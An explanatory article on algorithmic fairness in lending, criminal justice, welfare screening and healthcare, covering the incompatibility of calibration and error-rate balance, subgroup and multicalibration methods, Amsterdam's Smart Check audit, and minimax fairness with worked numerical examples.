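If two groups have the same *x* and *y* but different base rates, this can hold for both only if *y* = 1 and *x* = 0, which means that every repayer scores 1 and every defaulter scores 0. Calibration and the two kinds of balance are therefore compatible only when prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. The running example meets neither condition, and its calibrated scores average 0.84 for repayers in A and 0.59 for those in B.

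Kleinberg and colleagues also show that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. Neither proof depends on how the scores are produced, so a judge who estimates risks by intuition faces the same limits as a computer.

### The spread of risk

Corbett-Davies and Goel draw a different lesson from the impossibility results. They think the conflicting criteria were poor measures of fairness to begin with, so giving one up is no great loss. Their main argument concerns what economists call infra-marginality. Whether a lender applies the same standard to everyone depends on how it treats applicants at the margin, close to the threshold, but error rates also depend on applicants far from it.

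Suppose another 100 people in group A with weak files apply for loans. The lender refuses them all, though ten would have repaid. The false positive rate in A drops from 38% to 9% and the true positive rate from 97% to 85%, although the lender's decisions about the earlier applicants have not changed. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a case in which a policy lowers a group's false positive rate while arguably harming the group. If prosecutors begin to charge minor drug offences, mostly against black people, and courts release these low-risk defendants before trial, the false positive rate for black defendants falls.

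Equalising the rates can also leave both groups worse off. Corbett-Davies and Goel estimated the risk that each defendant in Broward County would be arrested for a violent offence, and assumed that society wants to detain anyone above 25%, which means accepting four detentions to prevent one violent crime. With this threshold, black defendants have the higher false positive rate. The least harmful way to equalise the rates is to detain white defendants above 17% and black defendants only above 31%. (The paper prints these thresholds the other way round, but its conclusion that the standard for white defendants is too strict makes sense only if they are swapped.) White defendants with a 20% risk then go to jail needlessly, while black defendants with a 28% risk go free. Since most victims of violence know their attacker, the harm from these releases falls largely on black communities.

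The same data cast doubt on the incentive that Hardt and colleagues hope for. They expect a worse error rate to reflect worse information, so that a decision-maker would close the gap by learning more. In Broward County, the information about black defendants was no worse than the information about white defendants. Given one random reoffender and one random non-reoffender, the risk estimates ranked the reoffender higher 76% of the time among black defendants and 75% of the time among white ones. Corbett-Davies and Goel then deliberately made the estimates for black defendants less accurate by grouping low-risk and high-risk people together and giving them all the average. The false positive rates became equal when the estimates for black defendants were right in only 57% of such comparisons, where chance alone would give 50%. A court could therefore equalize false positive rates by using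 less information about defendants.

Corbett-Davies and Goel prefer to apply one threshold to the most accurate risk estimates available, using group membership where it improves accuracy. *Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* (2019) supports this emphasis on accuracy. It measures how far decisions depart from the single-threshold standard and proves that, within a margin, more accurate classifiers depart from it less, both overall and within each group. But the standard works well only if the predicted outcome is measured well, and Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that recorded arrests can overstate the risk that minorities pose. They also allow different thresholds where the consequences of a decision differ, for instance if detention does more damage in one community than in another.

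So unequal error rates don't prove that anyone applied a double standard, but they can still matter a great deal to the people who suffer the errors. Chouldechova considers a court that gives the maximum penalty to everyone labelled high risk and the minimum to everyone else. Among defendants who would not reoffend, the gap between the groups' average penalties equals the difference between the two penalties times the difference between the groups' false positive rates. If the penalties were five years and one year, and the false positive rates were those in ProPublica's data, black defendants who don't reoffend would get about ten months more, on average, than white defendants who don't.

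### What a member of the group can still lose

Under the equalised-odds rule, 66% of repayers in each group get loans, but no individual repayer has a 66% chance. In group B, the 18 repayers with strong files are certain to get a loan, the 12 with thin files have a 38% chance, and the 4 with weak files have no chance. In group A, the 24 repayers with thin files have an 8% chance. The rule constrains only group averages, so the lender can choose how chances vary within each group.

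Dwork and colleagues give three examples of what can go wrong under positive-rate parity. In one, talented members of a minority tend to study engineering and less talented ones finance, while the reverse is true in the rest of the population. An employer who doesn't know this and looks for talent among finance graduates may hire equal shares of both groups and still pick the less talented members of the minority.

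An organisation may also deliberately accept unqualified members of a group to build a case against accepting any in future, which Dwork and colleagues call a self-fulfilling prophecy. In the running example, the lender could fill B's 60 places with all 40 weak files and 20 of the thin ones, refusing everybody with a strong file. Parity would hold, about 50 of the 60 borrowers would default, and the lender could then cite the group's poor record. A milder version apparently occurs when auditors count how many minority candidates a firm interviews but don't check whether it invited the best ones. Equalised odds offers some protection against the lender's scheme, because only 29% of B's repayers would get loans, and the lender would have to hold A's repayers to the same low rate.

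The remaining example relies on the fact that equal rates for a group guarantee nothing for the smaller groups within it. An advertiser can show an advert to equal shares of a minority and of everyone else, but pick minority members who are likely to want the product and other people who are unlikely to. Nearly everyone who clicks will then belong to the minority, even though exposure was equal.

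A lender can satisfy calibration just as easily in bad faith. A bank that wants to avoid black customers could score applicants by postcode alone, ignoring their incomes and credit histories. If black and white residents of each area default equally often, the scores are calibrated. Corbett-Davies and Goel compare this to redlining, the illegal practice of refusing loans to whole neighbourhoods. The lender in the running example could go further and give everyone in B a score of 0.34. That score is calibrated, since 34% of the group would repay, but it is below the threshold of 1/2. The lender would therefore reject all 100 applicants in B, including 20 whose strong files give them a 90% chance of repaying.

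Rates also cannot show why a score favours one group. Hardt and colleagues demonstrate this with two imaginary worlds. In one, the most accurate score relies partly on something like a great-great-grandfather's profession, which helps predict repayment only because it indicates the applicant's group. In the other, the score uses only wealth, which directly affects repayment and happens to differ between groups. Many people would call only the first score racial profiling. But group, score and outcome have exactly the same statistical relationship in both worlds, so any test that uses only those three must give the same result for both scores.

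### Patterns that no single case reveals

Hardt and colleagues recommend equalised odds as a way to find problems that need a closer look. They don't treat meeting it as proof of fairness, or violating it as proof of unfairness, because a lender can do either for many wrong reasons. For finding such problems, rates have an advantage over individual complaints. A person in B with a thin file sees one refusal, which was reasonable on the evidence the lender had. Only a count of all the decisions shows how much worse B's repayers fare than A's. It also shows that most of those refused had thin files, so the lender knows where to look for better information.

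Independent counts of this kind are still uncommon for systems in public use, according to *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency based on five years of decisions. One of the most detailed counts is for Smart Check, a model that Amsterdam built to decide which welfare applications its investigators should examine. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes the project. The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations and gave it 15 facts about each applicant, leaving out gender, nationality and age. Investigators could ask a flagged applicant for bank statements or make an unannounced home visit. More than half of the city's investigations of applications found nothing wrong.

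The journalists at Lighthouse Reports obtained the model and had the city run their tests on its data. For the first version they report these rates:

| Measure | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 17.68% | 13.70% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those not worth investigating (false positive rate) | 43.88% | 25.86% |
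| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 33.33% | 39.60% |

The model was harder on non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures and harder on Dutch applicants by the last. As with COMPAS, the measures conflict because the groups have different base rates. The figures imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants and 47% of the Dutch ones were worth investigating. These base rates are uncertain because they rest on the judgement of the city's own staff, and the city admitted that its labels were open to subjective interpretation.

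The city chose to equalise the second measure because it held that an investigation without cause is a burden and each group should carry the same share of it. It corrected the model by reweighting the training data. Among past cases that had deserved investigation, it gave more weight to applicants with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western nationality. It did the reverse among cases that had not deserved investigation. Before the correction, non-Western applicants were almost twice as likely as Western applicants to be wrongly flagged. Afterwards the two rates were nearly equal. The city stated in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process did.

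The gap in the last row of the table grew as the model improved by the city's measure. Lighthouse Reports calls such a trade-off mathematically guaranteed, which slightly overstates the theorems. They show that no model can close every gap while base rates differ and prediction is imperfect, but they allow a better model to narrow several gaps at once.

In 2023 the city tested the corrected model on nearly 1,600 real applications, and the bias reversed. The first version had been biased against men, but now women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants fared worse than non-Dutch ones. The model also flagged more people than caseworkers did and was no better at identifying those who deserved investigation. Lighthouse Reports could not fully explain the reversal. The threshold for flagging was probably too low, because more than half of the training cases had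 deserved investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. But that alone wouldn't reverse the bias. With so few applications, chance may have played a part.

Amsterdam ended the pilot that November and went back to relying on caseworkers. The city's tests had found that the caseworkers, too, were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Nobody had known this until the city counted their decisions as a baseline for the model. That is perhaps the best argument for measuring group rates, but it is a weaker argument for correcting a model until the rates match. In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, the researcher Hilde Weerts argues for addressing the causes of discrimination instead of adding "some optimization on top" afterwards.

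Reweighting by nationality also affected full-time parents, a side effect the city didn't look for. They had a higher false positive rate than other applicants from the start, and Lighthouse Reports found that the correction widened the gap. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned officials of a similar problem. He wrote that even if the model treated migrants fairly as a group, it could still discriminate against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain postcodes.

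## Fairness for many overlapping groups

De Zwart's warning about migrant women has a simple mathematical form. Suppose a population contains equal numbers of blue men, blue women, green men and green women, and half of each would reoffend if released. A court jails every blue man and every green woman, and nobody else. These are the court's false positive rates, with jail as the "positive" decision:

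| | Men | Women | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Green | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The true positive rates are the same, so the court satisfies equalised odds for colour and for gender. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) introduced this kind of example in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* and named the problem after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour a party. The problem can arise unintentionally, because equalising the rates for men, women, blue people and green people does not limit the rate for blue men. In later work on average individual fairness, Kearns and colleagues call the equal rates "cold comfort" to a blue man.

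Their remedy is to require nearly equal rates for every group defined by a combination of protected attributes. With 18 yes-or-no attributes, there are 262,144 ways to choose which ones to combine. The data needed to estimate all the rates grows only in proportion to the number of attributes, so the main difficulty is computation.

The list of groups can't include every possible set of people, though, because every imperfect rule would then fail. For example, the 16 people in group B whom the baseline lender wrongly refuses would count as a group with a true positive rate of zero. Kearns and colleagues therefore admit only groups with fairly simple definitions. Formally, the family of definitions must have a bounded VC dimension, which measures how many different ways the family can divide up a population.

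For each group *g* on the list, let α be the share of the whole population who belong to *g* and would not reoffend. Let β be the gap between the group's false positive rate and the overall one. The rule passes if αβ ≤ γ for every group, where γ is a tolerance chosen in advance. For the blue men, α is 1/8 and β is 1/2, so αβ is 1/16 and the court's rule fails if γ is any smaller. Multiplying by α allows larger gaps in smaller groups, whose rates are harder to estimate.

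### Searching for the worst-treated group

Checking a rule means finding the group with the largest violation, but there are far too many groups to check one at a time. Kearns and colleagues proved that this search is equivalent to a well-known problem in learning theory.

Suppose an auditor tries to guess, from protected attributes alone, whom the court has jailed. The court jails half the population, so a coin toss is right half the time. Knowing only colour or only gender doesn't help, but guessing "jailed" for blue men and "free" for everyone else is right three-quarters of the time. In general, the auditor can beat a coin toss exactly when some group has an unusual jailing rate, and can use the successful guesses to find such a group. To audit false positive rates, the auditor makes the same guesses only about people who would not reoffend.

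Agnostic learning means finding the best prediction rule of a given type without assuming that any rule of that type is fully correct. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no efficient method always succeeds at this, even when the groups are simple combinations of attributes, so no efficient audit can guarantee that it will find every violation. But common methods such as regression often do well on problems that are hard in the worst case, and they can serve as auditors. Any violation they find is real, but they may find none even when violations exist.

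Kearns and colleagues train a fair rule through a game between a learner and an auditor. In each round, the learner picks the rule with the lowest total of errors and penalties for unfairness to groups the auditor has already found. The auditor then looks for the group that fares most unequally under all the learner's rules so far, taken together, and adds a penalty for unfairness to that group. The result is a lottery over all the rules the learner has picked. If both players could solve their problems perfectly, one version of the game would provably come close to the most accurate lottery within the tolerance. Some lottery is always within the tolerance, because jailing everyone or nobody gives all groups equal rates.

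Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning*, tried the game on four datasets, using regression for both players. In one, the task was to predict which of 1,994 American communities had high rates of violent crime. Eighteen attributes, mostly about race, defined the groups. The most accurate model misclassified 12% of communities and had a violation of 0.026, equivalent to a gap of 26 percentage points for a group that makes up 10% of the data. Reducing the violation below 0.005 raised the error to 16%. In the earlier experiment on the same data, removing the violation completely raised the error to about 21%. Labelling every community "low crime" would give an error of 30%.

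They also tested whether gerrymandering happens by accident, by training models that equalised false positive rates only for single attributes. On three of the four datasets, these models left much larger violations in the subgroups than the game did. On the fourth, which concerns who passes the bar exam, the two methods did about equally well.

All the figures come from the training data, so they don't show how the models would treat new people. On census data about income, the game had not converged after 180,000 rounds. But the auditor did pass one independent check. With only two protected attributes in the crime data, Kearns and colleagues could test 400 groups directly, and the largest violation fell from 0.028 to below 0.0028 over 1,300 rounds. During those rounds, the bias changed direction several times, much as it did in Amsterdam. The first model wrongly predicted high crime mostly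 in white communities, and the seventh-round model did so mostly in black ones.

### Correcting scores until every group is right

The objections to requiring equal error rates for two groups multiply when the requirement covers thousands. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), working independently, strengthened calibration instead in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*. They wanted to rule out lenders like the one in the previous section, who gives everyone in group B a score of 0.34.

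Their criterion, multicalibration, requires scores to be calibrated within every group on a list, and the groups can overlap. For each group and each score *v*, the average chance of the outcome among members with that score must be within a tolerance α of *v*. The definition exempts up to a fraction α of each group, to allow for sets too small to estimate.

Training starts by giving everyone a score of 1/2. The procedure then looks for a listed group and a score where the average is off by more than α, shifts those people's scores by the size of the error, and repeats until it finds no more errors that large. Suppose the lender's list contains A, B, strong files, thin files and weak files. The last column of the table is the sum of the squared differences between each applicant's score and their true chance of repaying.

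| Group and current score | Applicants | Corrected score | Total squared error afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone (start) | 200 | 0.50 | 25.1 |
| A at 0.50 | 100 | 0.71 | 20.7 |
| B at 0.50 | 100 | 0.34 | 18.1 |
| Strong at 0.71 | 50 | 0.90 | 16.3 |
| Strong at 0.34 | 20 | 0.90 | 10.1 |
| Thin at 0.71 | 30 | 0.80 | 9.8 |
| Thin at 0.34 | 40 | 0.30 | 9.7 |
| Weak at 0.71 | 20 | 0.10 | 2.3 |
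| Weak at 0.34 | 40 | 0.10 | 0 |

"People in B with thin files" isn't on the list, but the procedure still corrects their score, because earlier corrections gave them a different score from people in A with thin files. With a tolerance of 0.05, the procedure would skip that correction and leave them at 0.34, because that is only 0.04 too high.

The last column also shows why the procedure must stop. Suppose *m* people have true chances *p* and scores *x*, and the scores are too low by δ on average, so that Σ(*p* − *x*) = *m*δ. Raising each score by δ reduces the total squared error by

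Σ(*p* − *x*)² − Σ(*p* − *x* − δ)² = 2δ × *m*δ − *m*δ² = *m*δ².

The first correction, for example, removes 100 × 0.21², or about 4.4. The same holds, with δ negative, for scores that are too high. With *N* people, the total starts at no more than *N*/4, since nobody's chance is more than 1/2 away from the starting score, and it can't fall below zero. If every correction covers at least *m* people and changes their scores by more than α, there can be at most *N*/(4*m*α²) corrections. The procedure ignores sets of fewer than *m* people because this limit depends on a minimum set size.

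A real lender has to estimate the averages from repayment records. Each correction affects which sets the procedure examines next, so reusing the same records risks fitting coincidences in them. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues reduce this risk with a technique from differential privacy, the study of how to limit what a calculation reveals about individual records. The procedure submits its current average for a set and gets a better figure back only if its own is clearly wrong.

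Multicalibration requires little loss of accuracy because every correction brings the scores closer to the truth. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that one can make an existing predictor multicalibrated while raising its average squared error by less than 6α. They also show that finding miscalibrated groups is, in general, as hard as the auditor's search in the learner-auditor game.

### What a correct average is worth

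Under multicalibration, the lender can't leave someone in B with a strong file at 0.34, because "strong files" is on the list. More generally, in every listed group a person belongs to, the people who share that person's score have an average chance close to the score. The groups needn't involve race, gender or any other sensitive trait.

An applicant in B who has a thin file and would repay benefits much less from the correction, because the corrected score is 0.30 and the lender still refuses. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues defend such results with a forecasting example. A year in advance, a forecaster gives city A an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days and city B a 20% chance. It then rains on eight of the days in A and two in B. The mayor of A complains that the forecast chance of rain was much higher for A's sunny days than for B's. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues argue that the forecaster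 did nothing wrong, because nobody could have known which days would be sunny.

The defence works only to the extent that the data are fair and the files are informative. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues say that multicalibration addresses discrimination introduced while learning from data, but doesn't correct data that are already unfair. If a person's file records only group membership, multicalibration guarantees them almost nothing. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also accept that a history of discrimination can justify preferential treatment, which multicalibration doesn't provide.

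### When two groups disagree about the same person

When an applicant belongs to overlapping groups, fairness to each group can require a different decision. Someone in B with a thin file would get a loan if the lender had to treat all applicants with thin files alike, but not if it had to treat everyone in B alike.

Multi-group learning looks for one predictor that does nearly as well on every listed group as the best available rule for that group. Different groups may have different best rules, so the predictor may have to combine several (Okoroafor, 2026, *Sample-Optimal Multi-Group Learning with an ERM Oracle*). The baseline rule does this in the running example. It makes 18 mistakes about the 70 people with thin files, compared with 34 if the lender approved them all, and 18 about group B, compared with 34 if the lender refused everyone in it. If accuracy is every group's only goal,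 the best decision for each of the narrowest sets of people the lender can tell apart always suits every group.

Demands for equal rates are harder to reconcile. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues use Dwork's example of two groups whose strongest students choose different subjects. If a score is balanced between the groups overall, forcing balance within each subject as well would be unfair to the best-qualified people in both groups.

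### Groups that nobody has listed

A lender may also be unable to see which group a person belongs to. In *Fair for All*, Krishnaswamy, Jiang and colleagues (2020) imagine an employer assigning candidates to one of two jobs based on two traits. One trait perfectly indicates the right job for women and the other for men, but the employer doesn't know anyone's gender. If the traits are independent and each is present in half the candidates, using the women's trait for everybody gets every woman right but only half the men. Tossing a coin to decide which trait to use gives the same overall accuracy, but gets 75% of women and 75% of men right on average.

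They generalise this into a "best-effort" guarantee, which compares each group's accuracy with the best that any available rule could achieve for that group. A group that is easy to classify then doesn't have to lose accuracy because another is hard. Their proportional fairness method chooses the lottery over rules that maximises the sum of ln *u* over all *n* people, where *u* is a person's chance of a correct decision. The logarithm falls steeply near zero, so the method avoids leaving anyone with almost no chance.

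Krishnaswamy and colleagues prove that if some available rule is right about everyone in a group *g*, listed or not, the lottery's average accuracy on *g* is at least |*g*|/*n*, the group's share of the population. This is because, at the maximum, moving a little weight to any other rule can't increase the sum. For a rule that is right about all of *g*, this implies that 1/*u*, summed over the members of *g*, is at most *n*. The average of *u* over the group is at least |*g*| divided by that sum, and therefore at least |*g*|/*n*.

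No method can promise more than this in every case. Suppose the lender must either lend to all 200 applicants or refuse them all, and 105 of them would repay. Under the proportional fairness lottery, the lender lends to everyone with probability 105/200, so each repayer has a 52.5% chance of the right decision and each defaulter a 47.5% chance. Changing that probability to improve one group's chance would reduce the other's by the same amount.

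For a group of one, the guaranteed accuracy is 0.5%, while a coin toss would give 50%. In experiments the method did much better on small groups than the theory guarantees, but on the COMPAS data it was right 64% of the time, compared with 75% for ordinary logistic regression.

A second method, BeFair, covers only groups that a linear formula can separate from everyone else. It keeps the number of mistakes in each of these groups within a fixed margin of the fewest that any available rule would make there. On the COMPAS data it was right 70% of the time, and its largest shortfall in any group was roughly half that of logistic regression. But the margin is a share of the whole dataset, so a group smaller than the margin has no protection.

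### A group of one

Subgroup parity has the same weakness. In a population of 200, one person is 0.5%, so at γ = 0.005 any treatment of that person passes the test.

Newer methods use data more efficiently but don't remove the problem. Okoroafor's algorithm keeps each group's excess error, multiplied by the group's share of the population, below a chosen ε. If ε is 0.01, a group that makes up 10% of the population can have an error rate up to 10 percentage points above that of its best rule. For a group that makes up 1%, the limit is 100 points, so the guarantee doesn't constrain its error. The general algorithm needs 100 times as much data to keep the same limit on excess error for a group one-tenth the size. A version that requires each person to belong to a limited number of groups, all of which can be listed, needs only ten times as much, about what it would take to train a model for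 that group alone. Okoroafor also proves that, under mild conditions, no method can achieve the weighted guarantee with substantially less data than the general algorithm.

Multicalibration needs even more data. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) measures the error as a weighted average, so small groups again count for less. Making that error ten times smaller takes about 1,000 times as much data if the list of groups can grow as the allowed error shrinks, but only 100 times as much for calibration without groups. The method of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues would need ten million times as much. An algorithm from 2025 achieves the factor of 1,000, and the 2026 paper proves that no algorithm can do substantially better.

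Learning can be faster if each group has some rule that is right about all its members. *A One-Inclusion Graph Approach to Multi-Group Learning* (2026) gives a method for this case whose error halves when the amount of data doubles, which is the best possible rate. The paper proves this only for a group chosen without looking at the training data, so someone who searches those data for the group that fared worst can't rely on the result to complain on that group's behalf.

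A repayment rate has to be estimated from many people, because each applicant either repays or doesn't. Estimating it to within five percentage points takes roughly 400 applicants. A narrower group's average is more relevant to the person, but there are fewer cases to estimate it from. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues note that protecting every possible subgroup would essentially require perfect predictions. Two models can both be multicalibrated and still give the same person different scores.

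Chouldechova and Roth conclude that the subgroup approach has the same weaknesses as group fairness, on a smaller scale. They also ask which groups should be protected. Combined with race or gender, even a style of clothing can identify people who need protection, though it may seem an odd attribute to include. If nobody thinks to include it, collecting more data will not help those people.

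## Minimax fairness: making the worst-off group as well off as possible

The lender in the running example satisfies equalised odds partly by levelling down, and any criterion that measures only the gap between groups permits this. Minimax fairness instead requires the lender to make the highest error rate of any group as low as possible, whatever the gap between groups.

### The objective and a short proof

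Let *H* be the set of decision rules the lender could use, including lotteries, and let *e*(*h*, *k*) be the share of decisions about group *k* that rule *h* gets wrong. Diana, Gill and colleagues (2021), in *Minimax Group Fairness*, look for the rule in *H* that minimises

max { *e*(*h*, 1), *e*(*h*, 2), …, *e*(*h*, *K*) },

where *K* is the number of groups. They point out that such a rule is at least as good for every group as any rule that equalises the groups' errors. To prove this, let *m* be a minimax rule and *V* its highest group error. Suppose some other rule in *H* gives every group the same error, *E*. Its highest group error is then also *E*, and no rule in *H* has a highest group error below *V*, so *V* ≤ *E*. Therefore

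*e*(*m*, *k*) ≤ *V* ≤ *E* for every group *k*.

If *e*(*m*, *k*) is below *E* for some group, the minimax rule Pareto-dominates the equal-error rule.

When the lender can see group membership, the baseline is already minimax, because B's error can't go below 18%. To equalise the errors, the lender would have to raise A's from 13% to 18%, which would gain B nothing. It could do this by refusing about eight of the 30 people in A with thin files, since each refusal adds 0.6 errors on average.

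The proof covers only the error rate the lender is minimising, so it doesn't show that minimax is better for everyone than equal opportunity, which equalises true positive rates. Equal opportunity raises the chance that B's repayers get a loan from 53% under the baseline to 88%, but it also raises B's overall error to 34%. Someone in B who knows they would repay has good reason to prefer equal opportunity.

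The minimax rule changes if the lender can't use group membership. Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney note in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025) that people commonly read the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act as ruling out separate models for different groups. In the running example, approving strong files and refusing weak ones still suits both groups, so the lender only has to decide what to do with thin files. If it approves each with probability *q*, A's error is 31 − 18*q* percent and B's is 18 + 16*q* percent.

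| Chance of a loan with a thin file | A's error | B's error | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 31% | 18% | 49 |
| 38% | 24.1% | 24.1% | 48.2 |
| 100% | 13% | 34% | 47 |

The lines cross at *q* = 13/34, or 38%. A higher *q* raises B's error and a lower one raises A's, so this is the minimax rule, and here it also equalises the errors. Diana and colleagues explain why minimax rules often leave at least two groups tied for the highest error. While one group alone has the highest error, the lender can usually reduce it a little at another group's expense, until another group's error is just as high.

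### Levelling down

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, imagine a system that predicts who will develop lung cancer and misses more future cases among black patients than among white ones. The hospital can catch more of these cancers by reclassifying black patients with the least certain "low risk" predictions as "high risk". This also leads to more unnecessary scans, which are much less harmful than missed tumours. At some point the extra false alarms become too many, and the system may still miss more cases among black patients.

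The hospital could close the rest of the gap by relabelling some white patients from "high risk" to "low risk". More white patients would then have undetected cancers, and no black patient would be better off. Mittelstadt and colleagues call this levelling down. They exclude cases where one group's loss makes another's gain possible, as might happen if the hospital had a fixed number of scans.

This can happen without anyone intending it. Equal opportunity doesn't specify what the shared true positive rate should be, so developers usually pick the most accurate model that makes the rates equal. Changing decisions reduces accuracy least in cases the model was unsure about, and both groups have such cases. The most accurate solution therefore raises one group's rate and lowers the other's until they meet. Mittelstadt and colleagues found this pattern when they ran introductory examples from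 two widely used toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. Developers often report only the size of the gap, which hides the loss to the better-served group.

Philosophers have long used levelling down as an objection to strict egalitarianism, the view that equality is all that matters. A strict egalitarian would have to welcome the hospital's second step, though it helps nobody. Most egalitarians also care about how well people fare, so they can reject it. Courts have sometimes allowed levelling down. When Jackson, Mississippi, had to desegregate its public swimming pools, it closed them, and the US Supreme Court let the decision stand. Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that the closure harmed black residents beyond the loss of a place to swim, because it showed them that the city would rather have no pools than integrated ones.

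Levelling down can also be a useful tactic. Benton County in Oregon suspended all marriage licences while the courts considered whether same-sex couples could marry, and gay and lesbian residents saw this as support. Similarly, a developer might deliberately make a model worse for a company's largest group of customers, so that the company can't profit from it until it works for everybody. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that this could be justified but think developers rarely level down for this reason, since they usually do it without noticing, through the way they select models.

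Their alternative is a minimum rate constraint, which requires each group's rate to reach some minimum rather than requiring the rates to be equal. In the running example, suppose at least 88% of repayers in each group must get loans. The lender then approves all the thin files in B and changes nothing in A. B's repayers do exactly as well as under equal opportunity, but A's repayers keep their 97% rate, and total errors are 47 instead of about 52.

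Mittelstadt and colleagues tested a minimum rate on census data about income, where the rate was the share of each sex that the model classed as high earners. When they enforced parity, the men's rate fell as the women's rose. When they instead raised the minimum step by step, the women's rate rose to match the men's, and then both rose together. Very high minimums made the model much less accurate, because more than three-quarters of the people in the data were not high earners. Somebody therefore has to choose the minimum, whereas the limit in minimax fairness depends on what the available rules can achieve.

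### A game between a regulator and a learner

For real data, Diana and colleagues find the minimax rule with an algorithm called MinimaxFair, in which two players take turns. A regulator gives each group a weight, starting with its share of the population. A learner then chooses the model with the lowest weighted average of group errors. The regulator multiplies each group's weight by exp(η × that group's error), where η sets the step size, so groups with higher error count for more in the next round. After *T* rounds, the result is a lottery in which each of the learner's *T* models is equally likely.

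In the running example with group membership hidden, the learner approves thin files whenever A has more than 47% of the weight. With η fixed at 1, the game begins like this:

| Round | Weight on A | Weight on B | Thin files | A's error | B's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Approve | 13% | 34% |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.55 | Refuse | 31% | 18% |
| 3 | 0.48 | 0.52 | Approve | 13% | 34% |
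| 4 | 0.43 | 0.57 | Refuse | 31% | 18% |
| 5 | 0.46 | 0.54 | Refuse | 31% | 18% |
| 6 | 0.49 | 0.51 | Approve | 13% | 34% |

The learner keeps changing its answer, but the average of its answers converges. After 13 rounds, it has approved thin files five times, and the average errors are 24.1% in A and 24.2% in B.

The proof that this works in general has two parts. In each round, the learner's weighted error is at most *V*, the minimax value, because the minimax rule is among its options and has an error of at most *V* in every group. The regulator, meanwhile, does almost as well over the whole game as if it had put all the weight on the worst-served group from the start. A standard result limits the shortfall to √(ln *K* / 2*T*) per round, for a suitable η. The highest average group error is therefore at most

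*V* + √(ln *K* / 2*T*).

About 3,500 rounds guarantee a result within one percentage point of the best possible when there are two groups, rising to about 23,000 rounds for a hundred groups. The groups may overlap, and the finished model doesn't need group membership as an input.

The lottery brings actual error rates close to the expected ones only if the lender draws a model separately for each applicant. If it draws one model for everybody, either all 70 people with thin files get loans or none do, and the highest group error is 34% or 31%, not 24.1%.

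The guarantee also assumes that the learner can always find the best model for the current weights, which it can for linear regression. For yes-or-no decisions, there is no efficient way to minimise the number of mistakes exactly, so Diana and colleagues used substitutes such as logistic regression, to which the proof doesn't strictly apply.

### The experiments of 2021

Diana and colleagues compared minimax with equal errors on the COMPAS data, using the same type of model for both and protecting groups by race and by sex at once. Under minimax, the highest group error was about 0.325, and some groups had errors as low as 0.295. Equalising the errors gave every group an error between 0.38 and 0.39, so even the group with the highest error under minimax would have been worse off. The equal-error algorithm could raise the error of the easier-to-predict groups to match the others only by choosing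 a model that was less accurate for every group.

They also predicted hourly bicycle rentals in Seoul, with the four seasons as groups. Seasons have no claim to fair treatment, but the example allows an exact comparison because both algorithms could solve it exactly. Moving from minimax to equality raised the errors for autumn and winter and left those for spring and summer unchanged. Such comparisons are rarely possible with linear regression, because algorithms that enforce equality usually need negative weights for some of the data. With a negative weight, larger errors on that data improve the model's score, and the problem is no longer convex, the property that makes it easy to solve.

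These results come from the training data. When Diana and colleagues held back a quarter of the bicycle data, which has roughly 2,000 hours in each season, the errors on that quarter were almost identical to those on the training data. Researchers now also use the minimax model as a test problem for optimisation methods, as in *Parameter-Free Non-Ergodic Extragradient Algorithms for Solving Monotone Variational Inequalities* (2026).

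### Pareto efficiency and intensive care

Several rules can share the same highest error. If the lender can see group membership, it could refuse eight people in A with thin files, raising A's error to 17.8%, and the rule would still be minimax because B's error is 18%. To avoid what they describe as unnecessary harm, Martinez and colleagues exclude such rules by requiring the minimax rule to be Pareto-efficient as well, so that no group's error can be lowered without raising another's. If a policymaker still insists on equality, they suggest finding this rule first and then worsening the results of the better-served groups, which at least shows how much worse off equality makes those groups.

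They also split each group's loss, for standard ways of measuring the error in a score, into noise that no model could remove using the available facts and the extra loss from sharing a model with other groups. The running example has a similar split. In B, noise causes an 18% error, and sharing a model adds 6.1 points when group membership is hidden. In A, the figures are 13% and 11.1 points. If the facts about each person reveal their group, a flexible enough model can avoid the extra loss from sharing, but the noise may still differ between groups.

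In one test, Martinez and colleagues used doctors' and nurses' notes to predict which intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital would die. They divided the patients into eight groups by age, ethnicity and whether they survived.

| Model | Average accuracy | Accuracy for the worst-served group |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 89.5% | 19.0% |
| Sampling each group equally | 79.4% | 66.8% |
| Minimax Pareto | 76.2% | 72.6% |
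| Minimax Pareto, then adjusted for equal accuracy | 72.4% | 72.0% |

The ordinary model was right about nine patients in ten, largely because most patients survive, but it did badly on those who died. The minimax model corrected this, but its average accuracy was 13 points lower. The further adjustment for equality lowered the average by almost four points and did not help the worst-served group.

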